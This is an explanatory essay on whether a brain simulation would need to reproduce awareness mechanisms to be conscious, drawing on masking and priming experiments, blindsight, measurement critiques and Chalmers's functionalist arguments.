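# Would a computer simulation of a brain need to reproduce its awareness mechanisms to be conscious?

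## What is being asked about a simulated brain?

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how activity in all or part of a brain changes over time. Some simulations track individual neurons and their connections. Others track only the average activity of large regions, and a program could also ignore the brain's interior and aim only to reproduce its outward behaviour. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether any such program could be conscious, and much of their disagreement is about whether silicon could do what living tissue does. Another part arises because most of what a human brain does is unconscious. People are not aware of how their brains regulate breathing, keep the body upright or pick out the objects in a scene. A simulation might therefore reproduce a great deal of organised brain activity, all of it unconscious. This raises the question of what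 makes some brain activity conscious, and whether a simulation would have to include it.

An experiment with briefly shown pictures makes the question concrete. In *Human single-neuron responses at the threshold of conscious recognition*, Quian Quiroga, Mukamel and colleagues (2008) worked with five epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients looked at pictures of familiar people, animals and landmarks. Each picture appeared for 33, 66, 132 or 264 milliseconds, followed by a mask made of jumbled pieces of other images, so that picture and mask together lasted half a second. Such a mask can stop a viewer from consciously perceiving the picture before it. The researchers asked the patients to attend to every picture and press one of two keys to report whether they recognised it. One patient never recognised a picture of the World Trade Center at 33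 milliseconds, but recognised it on three of eight trials at 66 milliseconds. A neuron in this patient's entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, fired five to eight times on each of those three trials and not at all on the other five.

These durations are not a fixed boundary. Across all the patients and pictures, the recognition rate was already 47% at 33 milliseconds, and it reached 96% at 264. The researchers partly attributed the high rate at short durations to repetition, because with only 16 pictures in a session, a patient could learn to recognise them by a simple cue such as overall colour. Still, the case is typical enough. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) puts the usual threshold at about 50 milliseconds between the onset of a picture and the onset of its mask, which falls between 33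 and 66. The patients were also reporting recognition, and a person who fails to recognise a building may still have glimpsed something. A convenient idealisation is that the patient sees nothing of the picture at 33 milliseconds and often sees it at 66.

Suppose a computer simulation of this patient's brain receives the same picture through simulated eyes. It gives the "not recognised" response after a 33-millisecond showing, but often gives the "recognised" response after 66 milliseconds. What would the simulation have to contain to experience the picture on the longer showing, as the patient did?

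### Experience and awareness

A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like for that system to be in the state it is in. There is something it is like to see red or to have a headache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat at 20 degrees. Awareness is a functional notion, and its definition mentions no feeling. A system is aware of a piece of information when that information is available for report, for reasoning and for the control of action. The patient who recognises the towers can press the right key, name the city and remember the picture later, and all of this belongs to awareness. How the towers look to the patient belongs to experience. (Many writers use the two words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

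Awareness and experience normally occur together in a healthy adult, so an experimenter who collects reports measures awareness and infers experience from it. This inference is reasonable when the subject is human, as the experimenter is, but it is in dispute when the subject is a simulation. A complete account of how the simulation gets from being shown a picture to pressing a key would establish whether it is aware of the picture, but not whether it feels anything.

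The awareness mechanism is whatever in the brain makes the difference between processing a picture consciously and processing it unconsciously. It may be a single system, several systems, or a kind of activity that many brain areas can take part in. Researchers have proposed candidates including the broadcasting of information across the brain, the brain's monitoring of its own states, and signals that loop back within the visual system.

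Some of the brain activity that accompanies seeing is not part of the mechanism that produces awareness. The World Trade Center neuron was active when the patient recognised the picture and silent when the patient missed it. Neurons of this type start to respond about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears, which is late compared with the known speed of recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues therefore thought it highly likely that they take no part in recognition itself. They probably help to turn what a person has perceived into a memory. In *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017) found that such neurons also respond to unseen pictures, but more weakly, later and with less consistent timing. A simulation that copied only these cells, and none of the processing before them, would copy an effect of conscious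 perception rather than its mechanism.

### Two ways to miss a picture

A person can be unaware of a picture for more than one reason, and what a simulation needs depends on the reason. The standard classification comes from Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*. They assume the viewer is awake and classify cases by how strong the signal from the stimulus is and whether the viewer is attending to it.

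Processing is subliminal when the signal is too weak or too brief for conscious perception. Attention can increase the signal's effects but does not make it conscious. The 33-millisecond picture was subliminal in this sense, because the patient was looking for it and still missed it. Processing is preconscious when the signal is strong enough for conscious perception but attention is elsewhere. If the patient had been busy with a hard task when the 66-millisecond picture came up, the patient might have missed it, but a shift of attention within a few hundred milliseconds could still have brought it into awareness. Dehaene and colleagues cite experiments in which people missed even a stimulus shown at the centre of gaze for 700 milliseconds because they were not attending to it.

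The classification is based on the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that a stimulus becomes conscious when activity spreads into a network of long-range neurons and sustains itself there. In computer models of this network, activity grows rapidly if it is above a certain level and dies away if it is slightly below. That level shifts with how alert the system is and with its spontaneous activity just before the stimulus arrives. This would explain how the same 66-millisecond picture could reach consciousness on three trials and fail to on five, although the experiment did not test this explanation, and lapses of attention could have contributed.

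The preconscious category is more awkward for a simulation. In a study that Dehaene and colleagues describe, people missed a word because an earlier target had occupied their attention. For roughly the first 180 milliseconds, the electrical response over their visual areas was large and nearly the same as the response to a word they saw. A simulation of those areas over that period would therefore contain almost nothing that distinguishes a seen word from an unseen one. Either the awareness mechanism operates later or elsewhere, or the people experienced the word but could not report it. Dehaene and colleagues think the second possibility cannot be tested scientifically, at least for now. Their classification sorts stimuli by what people can report, so it is primarily a classification of awareness. It also classifies experience only if people never experience anything they cannot report.

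Some information in the brain never becomes conscious, however strong the stimulus or the attention. Dehaene and colleagues list three kinds. The first is stored in the strengths of connections between neurons and does not show up in their firing until the brain uses it. The second is spread across the firing of many cells, with no small group that signals it explicitly. The third is in circuits, such as those controlling respiration, that lack two-way links with the wider network. A complete simulation would copy all of this, but a builder might hope to leave some of it out.

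### What a complete copy would copy

To say that a simulation copies a brain "functionally" is vague until somebody says what has to match. The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives a definition in three parts. One specifies a system's functional organisation by giving

1. a number of abstract components,
2. for each component, a set of possible states, and
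3. the dependency relations: how the state of each component depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous states.

In symbols, if *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the state of component *i* at time *t* and *x*(*t*) is the input, the third part supplies a rule *s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *f*ᵢ(*s*₁(*t*), …, *s*ₙ(*t*), *x*(*t*)) for every component, and a rule for the output. The definition places no condition on what the components are made of. A physical system has the organisation if one can divide it into parts whose states actually depend on one another as the rules specify. A network of silicon chips, one for each neuron, could in principle meet this condition. There is a separate dispute about whether an ordinary computer running a program meets it.

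A system can be divided into components at different levels of detail, or grains, and it has a different functional organisation at each. At a very coarse grain, a brain has two components, its left and right hemispheres, and many other things share that organisation. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's behaviour, including how it would behave in circumstances that never arise. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, but he would also count other cells as components if they turn out to matter.

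Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organisation at such a grain and are also in corresponding states. Chalmers illustrates the need for the second condition with a sleeping twin, who might share his organisation but certainly does not share his experiences. In the trials with the 66-millisecond picture, the patient had the same brain and was shown the same image all eight times, yet the outcome varied. A copy of the patient on a successful trial would therefore have to match the patient's state when the picture appeared. A copy with all the right connections but in a slightly different state might miss the towers.

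With these definitions, Chalmers states the principle of organisational invariance: if a system has conscious experiences, then any functional isomorph of it has experiences of exactly the same quality. He means that the laws of the actual world rule out an isomorph without experience, even if one is conceivable. The case for the principle rests on thought experiments about replacing neurons one at a time. Computational functionalism is a related, broader view that consciousness arises whenever the right computations take place, in a machine or in a brain. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) treat this view as common and challenge it with a simulation of their own.

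### Three claims about the awareness mechanism

People who ask whether a simulated brain would need the mechanisms of awareness may have any of three claims in mind.

1. The necessity claim: a simulation has no experience unless it reproduces the awareness mechanism.
2. The mechanism-alone claim: a simulation that reproduces the awareness mechanism has experience, whatever else it leaves out.
3. The whole-copy claim: a simulation that reproduces the brain's entire functional organisation, at a fine enough grain and in corresponding states, has experience.

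One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A petrol engine will not run without its spark plugs, a spark plug on a bench drives nothing, and a complete copy of the engine runs. Awareness mechanisms might be like spark plugs, in which case the necessity and whole-copy claims would be true and the mechanism-alone claim false. The whole-copy claim, which organisational invariance supports, does not by itself establish necessity, because it covers only systems organised like the brain and leaves open whether something organised quite differently could have experience. If the mechanism alone were enough, a working copy of the whole brain would have at least some experience, since it would contain the mechanism. Organisational invariance further implies that this experience would be the same as the original's.

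The contrast between seen and unseen pictures provides only indirect evidence about these claims, because it compares two conditions in a brain where everything else is already in place. At best, it identifies what shifts such a brain from unconscious to conscious processing. It cannot show that the same mechanism would produce experience without the rest of the brain, or that a system with a different design would need that mechanism to be conscious.

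For a neuron-by-neuron functional copy, the necessity claim makes no practical difference. If the awareness mechanism consists of neurons affecting one another in certain ways, then a copy with a counterpart for every neuron and every such effect contains the mechanism, even if its builders do not know which part it is. The exception is a mechanism that depends on something other than functional organisation. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a physical system's irreducible causal power over its own states, allows for this exception. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, consider a program that simulates the biophysics of the relevant neurons and synapses in detail, and so reproduces every functional role as well as the behaviour. They argue that it would not be conscious because simulated causes lack real causal power, just as a simulation of a giant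 star does not bend space-time around the computer. This is an objection to the whole-copy claim, and adding a better awareness module to the program would not answer it.

The necessity claim matters for simulations that fall short of a full copy. A partial simulation, containing only the patient's visual areas, might respond more strongly to the 66-millisecond picture than to the 33-millisecond one but have no means of reporting either. It lacks the awareness mechanism if that mechanism is a network reaching into the frontal and parietal lobes. If the mechanism instead consists of loops within the visual areas, the simulation may already have it, and may have experience that it cannot report. A coarse simulation, with equations that describe whole regions, might reproduce the threshold near 50 milliseconds quite accurately because the modeller fitted a number to the data. It may still leave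 out whatever the neurons do to produce that threshold.

A simulation that matches only behaviour can leave out even more. A few lines of code could measure how long the picture stayed on the screen, answer "not recognised" at 33 milliseconds, and answer "recognised" at random on three-eighths of the 66-millisecond trials. Its reports on this task would be statistically indistinguishable from the patient's, but nobody would think it saw the towers. A program that matched everything the patient could say and do about the picture, however, would have to make information about it available for conversation, planning and action. That is awareness by definition, even if the program did this differently from a brain. The necessity claim can therefore be read weakly, as saying that a simulation needs some mechanism that makes it aware, or strongly, as saying that it needs the one brains use. If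 the strong reading is right, a program could pass every behavioural test and still lack what experience requires.

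## How much does the brain do without awareness?

A simulation that lacked the awareness mechanism might still do everything that the brain does unconsciously. Psychologists estimate how much that is with two kinds of measurement. For a direct measure, they ask people about a stimulus, such as whether it appeared or which of two things it was. For an indirect measure, they look for an effect of the stimulus on something else, such as the brain's electrical activity or the speed of a response to a later stimulus. If a stimulus has such an effect on people who can neither report it nor guess it better than chance, psychologists usually conclude that their brains processed it unconsciously.

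Many of these experiments use priming, in which one stimulus (the prime) changes how people respond to a later one (the target). Experimenters often hide the prime with masks, which seem to spare the early stages of processing. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* cites recordings from single neurons in monkeys, in which a mask reduced or cut short the later activity that a stimulus evoked but largely spared the first wave of activity travelling inward from the eyes.

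### Priming with unseen numbers

Dehaene (2009), in *L’inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, describes an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 1998. On each trial, a string of random letters appeared for 71 milliseconds, followed by a number, the prime, for 43 milliseconds. A second random string then covered the prime for 71 milliseconds, and a second number, the target, appeared for 200 milliseconds. Prime and target were each 1, 4, 6 or 9, written as a digit or as a word. Participants pressed a key with one hand if the target was larger than 5 and with the other if it was smaller, and the instructions changed halfway through the experiment. A trial was congruent if both numbers corresponded to the same hand, as with SIX followed by 9, and incongruent if they corresponded to different hands, as with ONE followed by 9.

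Participants responded faster on congruent trials, even when the prime and the target were in different notations. Visual resemblance cannot explain this, since SIX looks nothing like 9. Scalp electrodes also picked up two signs of preparation to move a hand, the first evoked by the prime and the second by the target. If the participants did not see the prime, then their brains, without awareness, identified a number, compared it with 5 and began to prepare the hand that the instructions required.

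The effect is small but easy to reproduce. In *Number processing outside awareness*, Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 18 students and almost identical timings, and found responses 11.3 milliseconds faster on congruent trials. As a direct test, they showed the same sequences again and asked whether the prime, rather than the target, was larger or smaller than 5. The students were right 54.1% of the time, slightly but reliably better than chance. The 1998 experiment used two other direct tests, and participants scored 56% when detecting the prime and 54% when telling it from a random string. Neither score differed significantly from chance, but the tests had only six and seven participants, too few to reliably detect such a small difference.

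The effect might also have had little to do with the meaning of the numbers. The four primes appeared repeatedly as visible targets, so participants could have learned to connect the shape of a 9 directly with one hand. Naccache and Dehaene tested this in 2001 by adding the primes 2, 3, 7 and 8, which never appeared as targets. The priming effect was 22 milliseconds for the old numbers and 10 for the new ones. Learned connections may explain some of the difference, but they cannot explain the 10 milliseconds. Greenwald, Abrams and colleagues found a similar result when people compared two-digit numbers with 55 (*Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing*).

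### How far the claims extend

*Levels of processing during non-conscious perception* (2007), a review of masking experiments, describes it as well established that stimuli people cannot report activate a broad variety of processes. Some of these processes are perceptual. In 2009, Kouider and colleagues found that face-selective areas of the brain responded less to a face when a masked picture of the same person came just before it, even when the two pictures differed. This suggests that the brain can recognise a person in different images, such as ones taken from different viewpoints, without the viewer's awareness.

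Masked words can also influence how people judge the meaning of the next word. *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, a 1996 study, found that this effect was reproducible but occurred only when the second word followed within about 100 milliseconds. Unlike a visible pair of words, a masked pair left no detectable memory trace that affected the next pair.

Other experiments concern decisions. De Lange and colleagues (2011) showed people a series of arrows and asked which way most of them pointed. The participants could accumulate evidence even from arrows that masking had made hard to see. When the arrows were clearly visible, they also used a strategy of giving less weight to later arrows once they had enough evidence. They did not do this when the arrows were barely visible.

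Some evidence suggests that unseen stimuli also affect the control of tasks. In an experiment by Lau and Passingham (2007), a visible cue told participants whether to judge the meaning of a word or its sound. They did worse when a masked cue for the other task appeared just before the visible one. But they had consciously learned what the cues meant. In their review of masked priming, Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer (2014) conclude that unseen stimuli can influence how people carry out a task they have already prepared for, but that setting up a new task depends on conscious vision. Attention also matters, since Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) found that the number-priming effect disappeared when people were not attending at the moment the prime appeared.

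Pessiglione and colleagues reported in 2008 that people can learn from rewards attached to symbols they never consciously see. In their experiment, masked symbols predicted whether a risky choice would win or lose money. Skora and colleagues later looked for the same kind of learning and did not find it, as they reported in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (2021).

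### Blindsight and the two visual pathways

Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence. The primary visual cortex receives most of the signals from the eyes, and people who lose part of it report that they are blind in the corresponding part of the visual field. Yet some of them do much better than chance when pressed to guess about stimuli there. This condition is called blindsight. The patient D.B., whom Weiskrantz and colleagues studied in the 1970s, could point towards lights and distinguish an X from an O while insisting that he was only guessing. Another patient, T.N., who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides, walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything.

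Patients with blindsight typically see poorly in the blind region, even when judged by their guesses, and they cannot read or recognise ordinary objects there. They also rarely use what they can guess unless prompted. A thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water visible only in the blind region. The information can guide a forced guess, but it is not available for reasoning and spontaneous action in the way that awareness requires. It probably travels through the midbrain and thalamus, bypassing the primary visual cortex.

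Two pathways lead forward from the primary visual cortex. The ventral pathway runs to the temporal lobe and is important for recognising objects, while the dorsal pathway runs to the parietal lobe and is important for guiding movements. In 1991, Goodale, Milner and colleagues described D.F., a patient with damage along the ventral pathway. She could not say how a slot was oriented, or turn a card in her hand to match it, but when she posted the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. Patients with damage to the parietal lobe can show roughly the opposite pattern, recognising an object but reaching for it badly. Milner and Goodale concluded that the dorsal pathway guides actions with visual information that never becomes conscious.

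This does not show that the dorsal pathway is unconscious or that awareness arises in the ventral pathway. D.F. could still see colours and textures, and some of her skill in grasping objects may have depended on feeling them at the end of each reach. The ventral pathway also responds to masked faces and words. Recognising objects would therefore not be enough to make a simulation of the ventral pathway alone aware.

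*Unconscious knowledge*, a 2011 survey, treated blindsight as strong evidence for unconscious vision, and many textbooks still do. The philosopher Ian Phillips disputed this in a 2021 paper, *Blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision*. He argues that the patients do see something in the blind region, but that it is so faint and so unlike normal vision that they are reluctant to call it seeing.

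His argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect a stimulus from how willing they are to report it. In this theory, each trial produces some amount of internal evidence. The amount varies randomly, but it is higher on average when a stimulus is present. A person answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. If *H* is the proportion of stimuli to which the person answers "yes", and *F* is the proportion of blank trials on which the person does so, then sensitivity is

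*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that the person cannot tell stimuli from blanks at all.

Suppose a patient has a *d′* of 1 and answers "yes" only when the evidence is at least 2.5 standard deviations above its average on blank trials. This patient will report about 7% of the stimuli. If the experimenter presents two intervals and asks which one contained the stimulus, the patient can choose the one with more evidence and be right about 76% of the time. The patient seems almost completely blind on the first test but does fairly well on the second, although both answers come from the same evidence. A cautious criterion could therefore produce the pattern that people take as proof of unconscious vision.

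Michel and Lau replied in the same year that this account may explain some of the studies, but not all the main findings together. A change of criterion can reflect a change in what a person perceives, not just a reluctance to say "yes". They accepted that some patients retain some awareness of some stimuli, but argued that in other cases awareness was clearly worse than the patients' sensitivity to the stimuli would predict (a shortfall sometimes called relative blindsight). Their claim is more modest than the textbook one. If they are right, blindsight shows that visual sensitivity and awareness can differ to some degree, but not that every patient who guesses well sees nothing.

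### Problems with the measurements

Healthy people can also be reluctant to say that they saw something. Peters and Lau (2015) tried to avoid this problem by asking for comparisons instead of "yes" or "no". Participants judged the orientation of a masked pattern in each of two intervals, only one of which contained a pattern, then chose the judgement in which they had more confidence. If people could discriminate patterns without any awareness of them, there should have been patterns whose orientation they judged better than chance but with no more confidence than they had when judging a blank. Peters and Lau found no such patterns.

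This is good evidence against one kind of unconscious perception, at least for simple patterns. It is weaker evidence against priming, where the prime affects the response to something else and might do so even when people cannot discriminate it at all. Confidence is also not quite the same as visual experience, and some researchers doubt that this method measures experience. In 2024, Amerio and colleagues used a similar approach to study tiny offsets between lines and found hints of perception without awareness but no conclusive evidence.

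A more mundane problem is how researchers select the participants who appear to be unaware. Many studies give everybody a direct test and analyse only those who score near chance. The psychologist David Shanks showed in 2017 how this can produce a false result. Scores on the direct test depend partly on luck, so the selected group will include people who partly saw the primes but were unlucky on the test. These people may still show priming because of what they saw, and researchers will mistake it for unconscious priming. This is a form of regression to the mean, in which people selected for unusually low scores tend to score higher when tested again.

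Having few trials on the direct test makes the problem worse. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis of 12 studies in which the direct test averaged about 82 trials and the indirect test about 335. A person whose true accuracy on the direct test is 55% has roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring 50% or lower on 80 trials. Many studies of unconscious processing will therefore include some participants who were at least partly aware.

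An indirect effect can also look more impressive than it is. Zerweck and colleagues illustrate this with the weights of newborn babies. Boys are on average about 100 grams heavier than girls. Anybody who guessed a baby's sex from its weight would be right only about 55% of the time, but a comparison of 3,000 boys with 3,000 girls would show a clear difference in average weight. Similarly, researchers who compare response times over thousands of trials can find a highly significant priming effect even if the individual response times contain very little information about the prime.

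To compare the two measures fairly, Zerweck and colleagues turned each response time into a guess by classifying the response as congruent if it was faster than the participant's median and incongruent if it was slower. These classifications were right 55.3% of the time, which corresponds to a *d′* of 0.27. The students' own guesses about the prime had a *d′* of 0.23, which was not significantly different. In two further experiments, the researchers varied the prime's contrast and its duration, from 10 to 80 milliseconds. The response times did not carry more information than the deliberate guesses at any level. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar method to 15 influential studies and found that most of them did not support the claimed advantage for the indirect measure.

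An accuracy of 54% doesn't show that people saw the primes, because it is very poor and unconscious processing may drive the deliberate guesses too. The conversion also discards information by treating a response one millisecond faster than the median the same as one a hundred milliseconds faster, which could hide a real advantage. But Zerweck and colleagues do undermine the common inference that people must have processed a prime unconsciously if it influenced their response times while they performed close to chance when asked about it.

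Some of the more striking findings have not held up well. Sklar and colleagues (2012) claimed that people could solve arithmetic problems they did not see. They showed an expression such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye while rapidly changing patterns in the other eye suppressed it from view. Participants then named a visible number faster if it was the answer. The effect appeared for subtraction but not for addition. A later Bayesian reanalysis of the data found generally weak evidence for this priming effect, and a direct test did not support the difference between subtraction and addition. *No Influence of Masked Priming on the Multiplication Fact Retrieval* (Didino, Brandtner and Knops, 2022) tested multiplication with a different method and reported no effect.

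Findings that the brain integrates whole scenes without awareness have also failed to replicate. Earlier experiments had suggested that the brain unconsciously detects when an object does not belong in its surroundings. Biderman and Mudrik (2018) could not reproduce one of the two main findings, and other researchers had already failed to reproduce the other. Mudrik had helped make the original claim, so hostility to it is unlikely to explain the 2018 result.

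The best behavioural evidence for unconscious processing can be gathered even when people are partly aware of a stimulus, which avoids the problem of proving that they saw nothing. Vorberg and colleagues (2003) used arrows as primes and targets, with each target also masking the prime before it. By changing the timing, an experimenter can make the prime harder to see while its effect on response speed grows. If conscious perception alone produced this effect, one would expect it to rise and fall with the prime's visibility. This pattern, a kind of double dissociation, is not completely decisive, because some models with a single underlying process can also produce it. So far, researchers have found it mainly with simple stimuli, such as arrows and colours, and not with sentences or scenes.

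### What researchers in the field agree on

Stockart and colleagues, 32 researchers who held different theories of consciousness, met three times to discuss how to study unconscious processing. They adopted a recommendation only if at least two-thirds of them supported it. Ten recommendations passed, and nine issues remained open. Two participants, Peters and Michel, contributed to much of the writing but withdrew as authors.

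The group recommended that experimenters ask people both what they experienced and what they can guess, on the same trials as the indirect measure where possible. The guess should be about the feature that is supposed to have the unconscious effect. For example, a study of whether people unconsciously process a number as larger than 5 should ask them to guess whether it was larger than 5. The group also recommended including blank trials, running enough trials on the direct test and showing that the result did not come from participants wrongly classified as unaware.

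Agreement was weaker on how to ask about experience. Most of the group (78%) preferred a four-level scale: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. Most also thought a trial with a brief glimpse should not count as unaware. A minority pointed out that someone may glimpse a flash without experiencing the feature in question, such as whether a face was angry.

Some fairly basic issues remain open. The group did not agree on whether researchers must show that people were completely unaware or can rely on a double dissociation. Nor did it agree on whether an indirect effect has to be larger than the direct one. Stockart and colleagues also say that when people deny seeing a stimulus but guess it better than chance, there is currently no definitive way to tell whether they saw it faintly or processed it unconsciously. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus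 in consciousness science*, welcomes most of the recommendations but expects deep disagreement to persist even if everybody follows them. This seems right for the last issue at least, because more trials would measure people's guesses more precisely without settling what a correct guess shows about experience.

Even so, it would go too far to doubt that any processing is unconscious. Nobody is aware of what the cells in the retina compute, and the experiments with arrows are hard to explain without some unconscious influence on movement. Early perceptual analysis and the preparation of simple, practised responses are therefore fairly secure examples. Phillips and Block have debated whether any such processing counts as "perception". Phillips considers this an open question, but one can accept that a good deal of visual processing is unconscious without settling it.

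It is much less clear whether the brain can process meaning, integrate information or control tasks without awareness. Number and word priming are real effects, but it is uncertain whether the people who show them are wholly unaware of the primes. The evidence that the brain can combine several unseen items into a sum or a scene is currently weak. Unseen cues may influence a task that a person is already prepared to do, but there is little reason to think they can prepare the person for a new one. A simulation without the awareness mechanism could therefore probably analyse an image and start a practised movement in response. Whether it could understand a sentence or work out how to follow an unfamiliar instruction is an open question, at least if it worked as the brain does.

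## Does unconscious processing show that functional organisation is not enough for consciousness?

People can prepare a hand movement in response to an arrow that they do not see. The brain activity responsible for this is organised and useful, but apparently it does not feel like anything. This may suggest that organisation is not what makes brain activity conscious, and that a simulation reproducing only the brain's organisation could be wholly unconscious. The argument has four steps:

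1. Subliminal processes have a functional organisation, and they guide behaviour.
2. There is nothing it is like for a person to undergo them.
3. So having a functional organisation and guiding behaviour are not sufficient for experience.
4. So a simulation that reproduces the brain's functional organisation need not have experience.

Step 1 is fairly secure for simple stimuli such as arrows. Step 2 goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the experiments measure awareness, and a person might experience a stimulus without being able to report it. If both steps are true, step 3 follows, since one counterexample refutes the claim that every organised process that guides behaviour is experienced.

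Step 4 does not follow. It would if functionalists thought that any organisation at all produces experience, but hardly anybody thinks this. A washing machine has a functional organisation, as does anything else whose parts affect one another. Functionalists claim that some particular kind of organisation is sufficient, and they disagree about which. They can therefore accept that many organised processes are unconscious, including many in the brain. Most computer programs cannot play chess, but it does not follow that a copy of a chess program on a different machine cannot play. (This comparison shows only that the inference is invalid. Playing chess is plainly a matter of functional organisation, and whether experience is too is the point in dispute.)

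A faithful copy would also preserve whatever functional difference separates seen from unseen pictures. When the patient in the earlier example missed the World Trade Center, the patient's neurons went through a different sequence of states than when the patient recognised it. A functional isomorph that started in the corresponding state would go through the corresponding sequence each time. So the patient's lack of any experience of the picture on some trials is no reason to expect the copy to lack it on the trials where the patient recognised the picture.

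Refuting organisational invariance would require two systems that go through the same functional states but differ in experience. Experiments on subliminal processing cannot provide such a pair, because researchers sort trials into seen and unseen by what people report. A report is an output, so if two trials end in different reports, the brain must have been in different functional states at some point before the reports.

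The argument is stronger against simulations that are not full copies. A simulation that tells left arrows from right ones and starts the correct movement does something a human brain can do unconsciously, so its success is weak evidence of experience. The more the brain can do unconsciously, the smaller the difference between conscious and unconscious processing may be, and a coarse simulation could easily leave that difference out.

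### Structural coherence

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers argues that explaining how the brain performs its functions does not fully explain consciousness. These functions include discriminating between stimuli, integrating information, reporting mental states and focusing attention. Neuroscientists can explain each one by describing a mechanism that performs it. But he argues that someone who understood all these mechanisms could still reasonably ask why experience accompanies them, which he calls the hard problem.

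The hard problem concerns what an account of functions can explain, not which systems have experience, so it does not support the argument from subliminal processing. Every system with a certain organisation might have experience even if nobody could derive this from a description of the organisation. Chalmers holds both that functional accounts leave experience unexplained and that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences.

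He connects experience to function through a principle of structural coherence. Under this principle, experience and awareness share a structure, and every experience has corresponding information in awareness, and vice versa. By awareness he means, roughly, that information is directly available for global control, that is, for guiding many kinds of behaviour.

Colour vision illustrates the shared structure. Colour experiences vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and intensity), and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. Each difference a person can experience between colours corresponds to a difference in the information available for report. The layout of the visual field also matches spatial information in the brain, and a more intense emotion has a greater effect on later processing. Chalmers accepts that structure does not determine everything about an experience.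 One can at least imagine two people whose colour experiences have the same structure, but with red and green exchanged.

Subliminal perception fits the principle of structural coherence well. An unseen arrow can speed up a practised response, but the person cannot mention the arrow, draw a conclusion from it or decide to use it for something else. Because the information affects one kind of behaviour but is not available for controlling behaviour in general, structural coherence implies that the person does not experience the arrow. A stimulus that people could freely describe and reason about without experiencing it would challenge the principle, but masking experiments have not produced one.

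This agreement is not strong evidence for the principle, however, since researchers classify a stimulus as unconscious largely because people cannot report it. Chalmers bases the principle mainly on familiar cases, in which people can compare what they experience with what they can say and do. He regards it as a strong empirical constraint, not a logical truth.

If the principle is correct, a mechanism that makes information available for global control will also be a correlate of experience. Chalmers interprets several theories of consciousness as proposals about this mechanism. Crick and Koch, for example, suggested in 1990 that experience depends on neurons firing in rhythm between 35 and 75 times a second. The rhythm might bind information about an object's colour, shape and motion, and bring it into working memory. Chalmers asks whether the brain also binds information that stays unconscious.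 If it does, binding is not sufficient for experience. Unconscious processing can therefore be evidence against a proposed mechanism without being evidence against functionalism in general.

### Before and after an experience

A better objection is that the difference between seen and unseen trials may not be the difference that matters for experience. *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (Aru, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012) examines the standard method, in which researchers present the same stimulus many times and compare brain activity when people see it with activity when they do not. Researchers had hoped this comparison would cancel out the unconscious processing common to both kinds of trial and leave only the activity that corresponds to the experience. Aru and colleagues argue that it also leaves activity that regularly comes before or after the experience. *The 'correlates'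 in neural correlates of consciousness* (De Graaf, Hsieh and Sack, 2012) makes the same point and distinguishes between the substrate, prerequisites and consequences of an experience.

A prerequisite helps to determine whether a person will see a stimulus but is not part of seeing it. The clearest examples are brain activity that occurs before there is anything to see. Dugué and colleagues (2011) stimulated people's brains with single magnetic pulses, which sometimes made them see a flash of light. The flash was 15% more likely at one phase of a brain rhythm of about 10 cycles a second than at the opposite phase, and the rhythm's effect extended over about 400 milliseconds. The rhythm already made a difference before the pulse arrived, and that earlier activity could not have been the experience of the flash.

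A consequence is brain activity that happens because a person has seen something. The firing of the World Trade Center neuron is probably a consequence, since people who lose the part of the brain that contains such neurons still see from moment to moment but cannot form new memories of what they see. Aru and colleagues also point out that people usually perform better with stimuli they see, so some of the extra brain activity may reflect better performance. Lau and Passingham (2006) found conditions that differed in what people reported seeing but not in how well they performed. Activity differed between these conditions in only one part of the prefrontal cortex, whereas earlier comparisons had typically found differences across a large network in the frontal and parietal lobes.

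To separate the substrate of an experience from other brain activity, researchers can produce the same experience in different ways and look for activity that is always present. Melloni and colleagues (2011) asked people to rate the visibility of an image hidden in noise. In one condition, people could see the image only if the sensory signal was strong enough. In the other, they already knew which image to look for. The brain's electrical response to seen and unseen images differed from about 100 milliseconds, but this early difference disappeared when people knew what to look for. A later wave, which many researchers had taken as a sign of conscious perception, differed only when people had to store the image in working memory. The most consistent difference occurred at around 200 milliseconds.

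This result is useful, but it doesn't identify the substrate, because two ways of making an image visible could also share a prerequisite or a consequence of conscious processing. The timing of the activity also depended on what people expected, so it is risky to treat any one moment as the moment of experience. Lesions are informative but can be just as ambiguous. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex need a stronger stimulus before they report seeing it, which could mean that this region contributes directly to the experience or helps strengthen a signal that becomes conscious elsewhere. *The contribution of the neurosciences to theories of consciousness* also treats separating conscious processing from its prerequisites and consequences as a difficult experimental problem, and Aru and Bachmann (2015) were still calling for better methods and a reassessment of earlier findings.

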